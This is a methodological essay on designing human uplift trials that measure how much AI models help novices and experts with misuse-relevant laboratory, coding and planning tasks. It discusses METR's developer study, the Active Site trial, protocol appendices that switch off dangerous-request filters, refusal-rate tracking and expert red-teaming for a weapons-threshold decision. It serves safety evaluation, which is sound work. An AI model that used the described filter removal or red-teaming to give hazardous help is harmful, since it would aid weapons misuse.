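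The ten written-task participants could keep going without repeating a question because there were about 200 questions. Based on the paper's allocation, they made nearly 400 attempts in total. That is enough to give a good estimate of how AI affected those ten people, but it is much weaker evidence about whether other novices would benefit as much. Strict alternation also let participants know which condition was coming next. Randomizing the order within each pair of questions would have avoided that.

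### What balancing the order can repair

A practice effect is an improvement from having done a similar task before. Suppose a model adds 10 points to a score out of 100, and people score 4 points higher on their second task whether or not they use the model. The measured uplift is 14 points if everyone works without the model first, and 6 if everyone uses the model first. If 30 out of 40 people work without the model first, the measured uplift is 10 + 4 × (30 − 10)/40, or 12 points. The practice effect cancels out, leaving the correct 10, only when the two orders are equally common.

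Because the two tasks may also differ in difficulty, the team can write two matched versions and randomly divide people into four equal groups.

| Group | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version A with AI | Version B without AI |
| 2 | Version A without AI | Version B with AI |
| 3 | Version B with AI | Version A without AI |
| 4 | Version B without AI | Version A with AI |

Each version now appears equally often with and without the AI, and equally often first and second. If version B is harder by a fixed amount, that difference also cancels out. The team still has to pilot both versions, because it cannot measure uplift on a version so hard that nobody succeeds.

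Balancing the order of conditions does not correct for unequal carry-over, which happens when what people learn from the first task depends on the tools they had. Suppose the true uplift is 10 points. People who start without the AI gain 4 points from practice, but people who start with it gain 10 because they learned a reusable method from the chatbot. The first group's scores would show an uplift of 14 points and the second group's would show none. With equal-sized groups, the average is 7 points, which understates the true uplift by 3. The average could instead overstate the uplift if people who started with the AI learned less from their first task than people who started without it.

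The team probably couldn't detect unequal carry-over from the data. With 38 people, a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated uplift is about 3 points. To check for unequal carry-over, the team would compare the total scores of people who used the AI first with those of people who used it second. That comparison has a standard error of about 11 points, so the team would usually miss a 6-point difference in carry-over. The team could compare only first attempts, but the standard error of the uplift would double to about 6.5 points, and the design would no longer reduce the number of participants needed.

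Carry-over between models also complicates rolling trials. If panel members use one model in spring and a newer one in autumn, the team cannot balance the order because the newer model always comes second. Comparing each member's autumn score with their own spring score would credit the newer model with everything they had learned since, including from the older model's answers. The team can avoid this by randomly assigning returning members in autumn to the new model, the old one or no AI, and comparing the arms within that round. The arms will then have similar experience on average. The result applies to people who have done such a task before, which is acceptable for a trial of experts but not for one meant to study novices.

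Within-person designs are best for experts on short, graded planning tasks that have several matched versions. In trials that test whether a model can teach novices a laboratory skill, each person should take part only once, because what they learn in one session will almost certainly carry over to the next.

### METR's developer experiment

An experiment on software productivity shows how a panel can fail even when the method of random assignment is sound. In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects, with AI allowed on only some tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). That August, METR began a follow-up in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories (METR, 2026).

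The follow-up kept the within-person design. Developers described each task before starting it, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it, and the developers recorded how long it took. The follow-up paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
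| 47 new developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers its late-2025 data only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect on developers' speed had changed. Taken at face value, the estimates show that AI had gone from slowing the original developers down to speeding them up, but both late-2025 intervals include no effect. More developers were now refusing to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One explained, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

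Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks on which METR didn't allow them to use AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

Random assignment could not correct for the refusals, because it only covered the developers who joined and the tasks they submitted. AI would probably have helped most with the missing developers and tasks, so METR thinks its estimates understate the speedup. METR notes that a minority of developers and tasks seem affected, which limits the error. In a misuse trial, the same bias would make a model look safer than it is.

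An outside reanalysis gives a rough idea of how much selection could matter. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) calculated a speedup of 6% across all the data, 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. Assuming that half of the potential data was missing and came from the high end, TFD arrived at about 20%. This is not a corrected estimate, because TFD deliberately chose values that favoured a large speedup.

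METR cannot say how much of the refusal came from the pay cut, but based on interviews and surveys, it believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause. A standing panel should keep its pay constant in real terms, so that a change in who returns is easier to interpret. It should also record everyone it invites and ask those who decline for their reasons.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept working without AI. It is also considering giving everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from holding tasks back. A third option, assigning each developer to one condition throughout, would also help with task selection, but METR expects it to increase refusals to join and reduce statistical power.

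### Would participants in a misuse trial refuse?

Novices in a laboratory trial have less reason to refuse than METR's developers did. They aren't giving up their usual way of working, and the organisers choose the tasks, so nobody can hold back the ones where AI would help most. In the Active Site trial, 64 of the 76 people in the control arm (84%) and 64 of the 77 in the AI arm (83%) attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

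Attendance does not prove equal effort, but Hong and colleagues also found that the two arms reported similar effort and frustration, even though participants in the control arm increasingly believed that AI would have helped them. Over the same weeks, participants in the AI arm came to see the AI as less useful.

The evidence is reassuring for novices in mid-2025, but it doesn't cover people who chose not to join. Active Site required people to accept random assignment before joining, so anyone unwilling to work without AI would not appear in the dropout figures. Their share may grow as students get used to doing all their work with AI.

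Experts are more likely to behave like METR's developers, especially in cyber trials, where many participants would be programmers who use AI agents every day. Short fixed tasks should help, because working without AI for two hours is a smaller sacrifice than doing so for half of one's work. The team could also promise control participants a session with the model afterwards, as long as they would not be returning as controls. If refusals remain common, the team should report how many people declined and treat the estimated uplift as probably too low.

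### AI use in the control arm

Some control participants may agree to work without AI and then use it anyway. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. This cheating makes uplift look smaller. Suppose 40% of people succeed with the model and 20% without it. If a quarter of the control arm secretly used the model and benefited fully, 25% of that arm would succeed, and the measured uplift would fall from 20 percentage points to 15. The trial would need nearly twice as many people to detect the smaller difference with the same power.

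Besides blocking AI tools, Active Site logged what people did online and put the arms in separate rooms. It also banned studying at home but could not monitor this. The four control participants who admitted to using AI were about 5% of their arm, and each had used it in no more than a quarter of sessions. Even if they had received the full benefit of AI, the measured effect would have been only about 5% too small. The true number of users may have been higher, since participants reported their own use.

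Zhang and colleagues had less control. Their platform recorded every call to its own models, but they could not rule out chatbot use elsewhere. They argue that participants had little reason to cheat, because most of those doing the written tasks were staff working in person for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. This argument is weaker for the 47 people who did the coding tasks. Answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists, which could serve as a weak sign of outside chatbot use. A control participant whose answers suddenly changed in this way would be worth checking, but some people write like that without AI.

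Paskov and colleagues list several other remedies, including restricted laptops, staggered schedules and an "amnesty" after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Staggered schedules matter more for a panel than for a single trial, because members who get to know one another can pass on what they learned from a chatbot. An amnesty works only if members who admit to using AI can still take part in the next round. Otherwise, those who most want to return will keep quiet.

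It is better to keep control participants who break the rules by using AI in the main analysis and report the results without them separately, as Active Site did. Some practitioners would remove them from the data, but the people who turn to AI may be those who were struggling most, so removing them can make the control arm look more capable than it was. For short tasks, the team can avoid most of the problem by having people work in a supervised room on the team's computers and finish the same day.

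## Writing a protocol in which the model can be replaced

A standing panel saves little time if the team has to write a new plan for every model and wait for ethics reviewers to approve it. The team can avoid this by splitting the plan into a master protocol, which it registers once, and a short appendix for each new model, much like the substudy for a new drug. It registers each appendix before anyone in that arm starts work.

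### What stays fixed and what changes

An item belongs in the master protocol if changing it could change the results even when the model stays the same. This includes the task, the grading and the AI course, since an easier task, a stricter grader or a longer course could each change the results. It also includes eligibility, the control arm's tools, the main outcome and the statistical analysis. The master protocol should also contain the rules for choosing models and for any early look at the results, because a team could otherwise write those rules to suit a particular model.

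Some of these items need wording that will outlast the current models. Active Site's chatbot course, as Hong and colleagues describe it, was not tied to any vendor and used no examples from the study's tasks, so a later trial could teach it again with few changes. For the control arm, the protocol can state a rule such as "no AI tools and no help from other people", because a list of blocked websites would soon be out of date. (Active Site let control participants read discussion forums but not post on them.) Each appendix can then list what the team blocked.

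The master protocol should also specify the method of random assignment. In the Active Site trial, an independent statistician generated the assignment from a public random-number service run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team had registered beforehand which times to use, so nobody could rerun the draw until it gave a convenient split.

The appendix has to describe the whole AI product, because the same model may be more useful with web search or more time to reason, and less useful behind a strict filter. Innovation Growth Lab's *IGL Trial Protocol Template* (2026), a general form for trials, calls for enough detail about each intervention to allow exact replication. Even a perfect description of a commercial model won't allow exact replication once the developer retires that version, so the team should also keep the chat logs. Rodriguez and colleagues needed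 the surviving transcripts to check the advice that mid-2025 models had given Active Site's participants.

Here is a specimen for an invented trial of novices on a written planning task.

| Master protocol, version 1.0 | |
|---|---|
| Task | One planning task in three matched, unpublished versions; each person gets one at random |
| Eligibility | Adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience who have not taken part before |
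| Control arm | The team's laptops and ordinary web access; no AI tools and no help from other people |
| Training | The same four-hour AI course for everyone, before random assignment |
| Main outcome | Whether at least two of three graders judge the plan adequate |
| Grading | Specialists who do not know which arm a plan came from |
| Analysis | Difference between arms in the share of adequate plans, counting everyone in their assigned arm; Fisher's exact test at 5% |
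| Size | 75 people per arm, with no early looks |

| Appendix 4: Model X | |
|---|---|
| Version | Developer's dated snapshot of 12 January |
| Settings | High reasoning effort; developer's standard hidden instructions, copy attached |
| Tools | Web search, image upload and code execution on; memory between sessions off |
| Safeguards | Filter for dangerous requests off; the model's own trained refusals unchanged |
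| Dates | First participant 25 January, last participant 19 February |
| Estimand | Effect of this snapshot, with these settings, compared with control participants from the same weeks |
| Daily check | Twenty fixed, harmless prompts each morning, with the answers saved |
| If the model changes | Stop new starts within one working day; report results with and without people who used the changed version |

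The daily check is meant to catch changes that the developer does not announce. Chatbots rarely give the same answer twice, so the team should look for a shift in how often the model refuses or how long its answers are. The check will still miss some changes. Ethics reviewers who have approved the master protocol can treat the appendix as an amendment, which should take less time to review than a new application.

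### One pinned model or the best available

The estimand row matters most, because two trials with identical tasks can still answer different questions. Let *Y*(*m*) be a person's result after working with model *m* from the first day to the last, and *Y*(0) the same person's result without AI. The effect of one pinned model is the average, over the kind of people in the trial, of

*Y*(*m*) − *Y*(0)

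A trial can instead estimate the effect of access to the best models available over a period. The AI arm's tools may then change while people work. If *m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₜ are the models on offer on days 1 to *t*, the effect is the average of

*Y*(*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₜ) − *Y*(0)

When the model is replaced partway through a trial, the overall effect can differ from the time-weighted average of the models' separate effects. Suppose an old model raises the completion rate by 10 percentage points and a new one would raise it by 30 if people had it from the start, but the new one is available for only the last quarter of the trial. Weighting by time gives 15 points. The true effect could be close to 10 if success depends on getting the early steps right, or close to 30 if the task takes a few days and people can start again.

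A company deciding on safeguards for its own model needs to measure the effect of a fixed version of that model. A government that wants to know what novices could do with AI in a given summer needs to measure the effect of the best models available, since real novices could switch when a better one came out. Repeating this second kind of trial exactly would require recreating the same sequence of model releases.

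### What the Active Site result estimates

Active Site's trial fits the second estimand. Hong and colleagues defined AI access by family, so any ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini model qualified. On 26 June 2025 these included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Participants in the AI arm gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, the 28th of 39 sessions, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, the 35th. They could use GPT-5 in at most twelve sessions and Opus 4.1 in at most five.

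The result estimates the effect of giving novices access to the three companies' leading models, without the usual filters, as those models stood from 26 June to 22 August. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* fairly calls it a "snapshot" of mid-2025 capabilities. The result does not estimate the effect of GPT-5, which arrived when 69% of the sessions were over.

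Comparing the AI arm's progress before and after 7 August would not isolate GPT-5's effect either. By then participants had six weeks of practice, and one of the five tasks had opened only at session 23. Subtracting the control arm's progress over the same weeks would help with both problems, but participants in the AI arm would still have whatever they had learned from the older models.

The statistical plan followed an international framework under which teams list events after random assignment that could change what a result means. Hong and colleagues listed dropping out, withdrawing and breaking the protocol, and they counted everyone in their assigned arm regardless. They did not list the arrival of a new model, but this does little harm here because their definition of access already covered new releases from the three companies. A team testing one pinned model should list an unplanned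 update and state how it will respond.

The trial also shows why an appendix needs exact dates. The paper's main text gives GPT-5's arrival date as 7 August, which was in the seventh calendar week, but a chart caption gives it as week 5.

### When a change reaches only some participants

Active Site randomly assigned all 153 people in one batch, and everyone in the AI arm gained the new models on the same dates. The two arms therefore remained comparable, and only the description of the treatment had to change. Paskov and colleagues similarly distinguish uniform changes, which can leave the comparison valid but mean the trial measures a changing system, from uneven changes, which give people in the same arm different treatments.

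Suppose 20% of people complete a task without AI, 20% with the old version of a model and 60% with the new one. If the developer updates the accounts of half the AI arm, about 40% of that arm will complete the task. The measured uplift will be about 20 percentage points, although the old version provides no uplift and the new one provides 40 points.

The team can separate the two effects if it knows who had which version and the developer chose the accounts at random, though with half as many people for each. It cannot do so reliably if participants chose for themselves. Active Site's participants could use any of the permitted models, and their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure text). Comparing heavy users of Claude with heavy users of Gemini would partly mean comparing different kinds of people.

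Updates are harder to handle in rolling trials because they reach participants at different stages, even when everyone gets them on the same day. If people start every Monday and work for eight weeks, an update will give some of them one week with the new version and others all eight. The simplest rule is to keep the old version for everyone who has already started and open a new arm, with its own appendix, for newcomers. If the developer won't keep the old version running, the team should record which version each person used each day and compare participants with controls who started in the same week.

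### Silent changes and frozen versions

All of this assumes that the team knows when a model has changed. Much of the evidence that teams may miss such changes comes from interviews by Paskov and colleagues, a group led by researchers at RAND, a US research institute. In July and August 2025 they approached 53 people with experience of uplift trials, some of them suggested by interviewees, and 16 agreed to take part. Two people independently coded each transcript for themes. The interviews covered 16 studies, which had a median of 110 participants, and seven of the studies concerned worst-case misuse.

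A practitioner working on a cyber trial started seeing "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and could no longer get the earlier version. If that happened partway through a misuse trial, measured uplift would probably fall, and readers might underestimate the model's capabilities. Paskov and colleagues add that longer trials are more likely to be affected by such changes than short laboratory tasks.

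The interviews show that practitioners have run into the problem, but not how often models change silently or how much the changes affect results. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, where people would know most about updates, and 14 of the 16 worked at US institutions. Two of the study's authors also worked on the Active Site trial. The interviews are more than a year old, and developers may handle versions differently now.

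The remedies Paskov and colleagues collected are developers' guarantees that a version will stay fixed throughout a study, identifiers that cover the configuration as well as the model, and secure access to stored versions. Each requires the developer's cooperation, so a team should get the terms in writing before it recruits anyone. The agreement should require the developer to keep the version available until the last participant has finished and the team has checked its data. It should also protect the team's right to publish. One practitioner said a contract could secure this right, though a small research group may lack the leverage to get it.

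A team can pin a model with downloadable weights by running it on its own computers. A frozen copy of a closed model may lack tools that the public product has since gained. In that case the trial measures the frozen copy, and the appendix should list the missing tools.

### Changing the plan after the trial has started

Even a well-prepared team will need to amend its master protocol. Active Site filed its main registration before participants began any activities, then registered a separate statistical analysis plan after the start but before unblinding, when analysts learn who was in which arm. This timing fits the definition in EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, which requires a team to write its plan before the analysis. A plan registered before the first session would have been stronger evidence, because by the second filing the team could have seen how participants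 were doing overall.

In the later plan, Hong and colleagues replaced their registered main statistical test with Fisher's exact test. The registered test relies on a reasonably large number of successes, and too few people succeeded. The replacement was correct and did not change the conclusion. The published one-sided p-value is 0.759, and the registered test would have given about 0.64, both far above 0.05.

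The team also changed the success criteria for some tasks. On the second day, after few people had passed the micropipetting warm-up, it added an easier standard that let participants move on. It lowered the yield required for an intermediate step in molecular cloning before anyone had submitted a sample, because the supplied kit could not produce the original amount. After the last session but before unblinding, it cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level. The original threshold was unrealistic given how little material participants received, so the team matched the new one to what its own staff could achieve.

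The virus production change matters most, because that task was part of the main outcome. The analysts who chose the new threshold did not know which arm was which, so they could not have picked it to favour either one, and the comparison is still fair. But the new threshold was easier to meet than the original, so a later round that went back to the old one would make its models look less helpful.

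In a rolling trial this protection is weaker. After the first round, the team knows which participants had which model and how each threshold would have changed the result, so it can no longer amend the protocol blind to the earlier arms. The team should make corrections before it unblinds the first round and then freeze the master protocol. If a later correction is unavoidable, somebody who has not seen any results by arm should make it, and the team should rescore the earlier rounds where it can.

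*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording each deviation as it happens and, if a measure has to change, reporting both the original and the revised analysis. A team in Active Site's position would therefore publish its virus production results under both thresholds, which requires no new measurements.

### What reporting standards require on versions

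*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarises two checklists from 2020 for medical trials of AI tools. CONSORT-AI, which covers reports of finished trials, adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist, including the algorithm's version and the policy on updating it. SPIRIT-AI, which covers protocols, requires a team to specify the system's intended use, how people will interact with it and how the team will handle updates. A model appendix puts most of this information in one place.

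*Principles and Guidelines* recommends pinning versions, but only in its discussion of how to keep the arms comparable. None of its 33 guidelines is specifically about versions, so a team could follow them all without pinning its model. One guideline recommends checking whether changes to the AI system during the study affected the results, and another recommends sharing a completed CONSORT-AI or SPIRIT-AI checklist.

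Published results often omit even simple facts. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that the reports companies release with new models may leave out whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

### When a new tool needs a new protocol

The team can cover a better model in an appendix, but some products change what the participant does. The team should check whether the participant still does the task, and whether the training, time limit, control arm and grading still suit it. If the answer to any of these questions is no, the team needs a new master protocol.

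| Change | What the team should write |
|---|---|
| A newer chatbot with the same tools | New appendix |
| A chatbot that can now read images | New appendix that lists the tool |
| An agent that does most of the task while the participant supervises | New master protocol |
| AI that operates laboratory equipment | New master protocol |
| Search engines whose AI features the team can no longer block | New master protocol, because the control arm has changed |

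The third row will probably cause the most disputes, because agents take over work gradually. A trial that used time as its main outcome would need a different measure for an agent, since the developers METR studied had trouble timing their work with agents. If the agent could finish the task with no useful help from the participant, testing the agent alone would cost less and show nearly as much.

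Laboratory automation may raise the issue soon. MATS's *Active Site*, a research training programme's page describing projects with Active Site's leaders, lists AI-directed automation among the subjects they are considering. It also mentions a new study of novices in 2026, which should show how much of the 2025 protocol a team can reuse.

Replacing the protocol too readily leaves results that can't be compared with each other, but using an old protocol for a new kind of product may produce a meaningless trend. Someone outside the team should decide whether to replace the protocol before any participant has used the product, because a team that already knows the result may be tempted to say an unwelcome one is not comparable with earlier ones.

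### Registering a sensitive protocol

A public registration could reveal which tasks experts consider good stand-ins for causing harm, or that a company has an unreleased model. But secrecy is not always necessary. Active Site used harmless materials and put its registration appendix and analysis plan online. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the paper and authorised it. Paskov and colleagues report support for such boards and for tiered access, in which approved reviewers see more detail than the public.

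A team that does need secrecy can file the full plan privately and release it later. Economists already do this for other reasons. The log for one unrelated trial on the American Economic Association's RCT Registry shows that the analysis plan stayed private until the trial was complete and then became public.

A team that can never release the full plan can publish a hash of it instead. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The AEA RCT Registry records two kinds, MD5 and SHA-1, for uploaded plans. Cryptographers can make two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash, so a team running a misuse trial should use a stronger kind, such as SHA-256. The team should also add a random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short appendix, such as the name of a model,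 and confirm the guess by calculating the hash.

A hash proves only that a file has not changed. A dishonest team could register ten plans with ten different main outcomes and later reveal only the one that worked. The public entry should therefore give the sample size, the number of arms, the type of outcome, the statistical test and the dates, and the registry should show how many plans the team has filed. An independent reviewer with access to the full file, perhaps at a national AI safety institute, can confirm that the published analysis followed the registered plan. For an unreleased model, the team can seal the appendix until launch day while keeping the master protocol public.

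## Deciding which new models need a human trial

A panel that supplies 300 novices a year can fill four arms of 75. That is enough to test three models if they share a control arm, or two if the team runs two rounds, each with its own control arm. Four frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, so most models will never be tested in a human trial.

The team can choose among new models with a trigger, a rule that opens a new arm when a quick test gives a certain result. It should register the trigger before the model comes out. Otherwise a company that doesn't want a trial could argue afterwards that the result was not worrying enough. In his essay for METR, Righetti makes the related recommendation that companies think ahead about which trial results would lead them to use their safeguards. If a model doesn't set off the trigger, the team has only given the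 trial places to other models, and the model should not be described as having passed a safety test.

### Three rules a team could register

The thresholds in these specimens are invented.

| Trigger | Rule |
|---|---|
| Benchmark gain | Open an arm if the model scores at least 10 percentage points above the last model tested in people, on a named set of hard, unpublished questions, averaged over five runs |
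| Better answers to old questions | Give the new model 100 questions that earlier participants asked, each with the conversation that led up to it. Open an arm if experts, who do not know which model wrote which answer, judge at least 20 more of the new answers workable than of the old ones |
| New tools or weaker safeguards | Open an arm if the product gains a tool that can carry out a step of the task, or if it refuses at least 20 percentage points fewer hazardous test prompts than the tested version did, on two checks a week apart |

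Each rule compares the new model with the last model tested in a human trial, because small gains add up. If five releases in a row each scored 4 points above the one before, a rule that required a trial after a 10-point gain over the previous release would never trigger, even though the fifth release would score 20 points above the model that participants had used.

A benchmark is the cheapest of the three to run, and in Righetti's twice-yearly pipeline companies would run benchmarks on every model anyway. But once a model has scored 92%, a later model cannot score 10 points higher. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. The rule should therefore count only hard tasks, and the team should replace the set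 once a tested model scores above about 80%. Righetti notes that many scores appear highly correlated even across different domains, so adding more benchmarks helps less than it might seem to.

The larger problem is that a benchmark leaves out the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to work with or without a chatbot. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the control group. A trigger based on benchmarks would have raised a false alarm in this case. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI helped novices substantially, but the models alone still often beat the novices using them.

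Applying the rule about tools and safeguards takes almost no grading, but a new tool has no effect on people who don't use it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the models could read images and might have helped with troubleshooting.

Whether a change in safeguards matters depends on what the earlier trial measured. Active Site's participants used the models without the usual filters, so its result already covers a novice who gets past them. A looser filter would therefore require a new arm in a trial of the public product, but not in this one. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio now regularly runs its BioTIER benchmark of 542 biology prompts on a range of models to see how their refusals change after release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most scores stayed flat between 6 October and 5 November, but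 the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This wouldn't trigger the specimen rule, which counts hazardous prompts. The rule requires two checks because SecureBio has also found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

Newer models can also refuse questions that older models answer. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused a benign question about preparing clinical samples, while Opus 5 and four models with downloadable weights answered it. This was only one question. The whole comparison cost $4.59 and no answer took longer than 27 minutes, so a team can use quick tests to check all three triggers on every release.

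### What Active Site's transcripts showed

The best case for replaying old questions comes from a reanalysis of the Active Site trial that Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published on 6 November 2026. They wanted to know why participants in the AI arm had done so poorly at molecular cloning. They looked at a step that participants could do entirely at a computer, which was to choose DNA fragments from a supplied set and decide how to join them.

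Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials. The original analysis coded 56 of them as having requested the right ones, though many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, with the right ones among them. Since only 12 went on to complete the task, this coding made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues went through the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

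| People in the AI arm | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made workable choices | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Completion rate among those with workable choices | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not finish, 27 used the wrong fragments and four used the right fragments with the wrong method. A good enough chatbot could have told these 31 people which fragments or method to use. The other 17 made workable choices but still failed in the laboratory.

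This weakens, but doesn't refute, the argument that text from a chatbot can't help much because laboratory work depends on practised manual skill. More than half of the people with workable choices still failed. Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as" 41%. It would probably be lower if everyone had made workable choices, because the people who chose well may also have been more careful workers. If the rate were 41%, 25 of the 60 would have finished, or 32% of the AI arm against 18% of the control arm. A trial of that size would detect such a difference only about half the time.

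Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the mid-2025 models on the same kinds of questions, and handled badly written prompts much better. In the example they illustrate, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong fragments and the wrong method, and a 2026 model gets both right. Turner (2026), in *November 2026 links*, quotes their conclusion that the models in the trial gave less help than a current text-based source could have. Under the specimen rule for old questions, a result like this would be a strong reason to open a new arm.

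### What a replay misses

One clear advantage of a replay over a benchmark is that its questions come from novices. Experts write benchmark questions and include the necessary detail. A novice may leave out the important fact or ask about the wrong thing, and a model that can handle such a question is more useful to the people the trial is about.

But the replay is only sound for one answer at a time. Suppose a participant asked which method to use, got bad advice and spent the next ten questions trying to work out why the experiment had failed. A better model would have given the right method, and the participant would never have asked those ten questions. Replaying all eleven would mostly test how well the new model troubleshoots a failed experiment that its first answer would have prevented.

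Testing a new model on stored questions can make it look worse than it is. If it asks for a missing detail, nobody is there to supply it, and the graders mark the reply as unhelpful. The model may also look better than it is, because the graders understand an answer that would have confused a novice, or because the novice would not have followed its advice. The stored questions are also an uneven sample, since some participants used the AI constantly and others hardly at all. Taking the same number of questions from each person who asked any would partly correct this, but there would still be no questions about the later steps from people who gave up early.

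Having a second AI model play the novice and continue the conversation may not fill the gap. When Bean and colleagues tried something similar, their simulated patients did not predict the failures they saw with real people.

A short test with real people would give better evidence. The team could recruit novices for an afternoon to do only the computational step, half with the old model and half with the new one. If 50% made workable choices with the old model and 80% with the new, about 39 people per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would show whether people act on the better advice, but not whether they succeed in the laboratory.

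Outside groups often can't run a replay. Paskov and colleagues note that published results frequently omit details of the method for safety reasons, and full transcripts are even more sensitive. The team that ran the original trial will usually have to run the replay or give a trusted group secure access.

### BRIDGE and the reuse of old participants

Replaying questions reuses what participants typed. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reusing participants' results, in a design called BRIDGE for models that predict which patients are at high risk of a disease. Hospitals update such models often, and a new trial for every version would be unaffordable.

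Suppose an old model has already been through a trial in which doctors offered extra screening to half of the patients it flagged. When a new model comes out, the team runs it on those patients' stored records. The results of patients whom the new model also flags count towards the new trial, and the team recruits new patients mainly from those whom only the new model flags.

In symbols, let *X* be a patient's record, *f*₁(*X*) the old model's flag and *f*₂(*X*) the new model's, each either 1 or 0. Let *Y*(1) be the patient's outcome with the extra screening and *Y*(0) the outcome with usual care. The trial estimates the average of

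*Y*(1) − *Y*(0), among patients with *f*₂(*X*) = 1

The team can reuse a patient when *f*₁(*X*) = *f*₂(*X*) = 1, because the model affects the patient only through the flag. If both models raise it, the doctor offers the same screening whichever model was running.

The saving depends on how often the models agree. Nercessian and colleagues took the 5% of cases that each new model rated most at risk and checked how many were also in the older model's top 5%. The overlap ranged from 2.5%, for two mammogram models with different training targets, to 64.8%, for two sepsis models that differed only in their input data. In simulated breast cancer screening trials, reuse cut enrolment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million while keeping 80% power.

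Besides agreement between the models, Nercessian and colleagues require that the two trials enrol similar patients, offer the same intervention and measure the outcome in the same way. They also require that doctors follow the model's recommendations in both trials.

### Whether two chatbots can give the same output

Unlike a tool that only raises a flag, a chatbot affects the participant through everything it writes, and two models will almost never write the same thing. The team could relax the condition and require only equivalent advice, as judged by an expert, but every answer in a conversation would still have to match. If two models gave equivalent advice 99% of the time, independently for each question, the chance that all their answers matched would be about 61% over 50 questions (0.99⁵⁰) and about 5% over 300. A participant who asked eight questions in each of Active Site's 39 sessions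 would ask more than 300. At 95% agreement, the chance would be only about 8% even over 50 questions.

A worse problem would remain even if the models agreed more often. In BRIDGE, the team can tell whether the models agree from a record that existed before the patient was assigned to an arm. In an uplift trial, participants ask their questions after assignment, and the questions depend on the participant and on the earlier answers. If the team kept only participants whose questions got equivalent answers from both models, it would probably keep people who asked clear, easy questions and were likely to do well anyway. It could not pick out the matching people in the control arm, because they never asked a chatbot anything, so the comparison would no longer be randomized.

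The requirement that users follow the advice is not met either. A doctor can follow a protocol to screen everyone the model flags, but a novice may misread a chatbot's answer, ignore it, or ask again until the chatbot gives a different one.

BRIDGE can't supply AI-arm participants for a trial built on long, open-ended conversations. It might work for a narrow product in which everyone submits the same form and gets one recommendation, as long as an expert judged the two models' recommendations equivalent. A change of model cannot affect control participants, who see no model output, but the team would still have to show that the people recruited and the internet they used had stayed the same.

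### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had to decide whether the model crossed its CB-2 threshold. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of the very specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace that expertise. The company already treats the model as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds, so the open question concerned experts.

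Anthropic based its reasoning mostly on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the models and then judged what they received. It also ran automated tests. In the red-teaming sessions, the models did not show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or technical guidance with well-calibrated confidence. If those abilities are what a specialist contributes to such a team, a model without them cannot replace the specialist, and a trial would add little.

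Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model probably had not crossed the threshold, but objected that the conclusion rested on so little evidence. Some evaluations may have used fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. If each expert independently had a 30% chance of drawing out a dangerous ability that the model had, three experts would all miss it 34% of the time, and ten would all miss it about 3% of the time.

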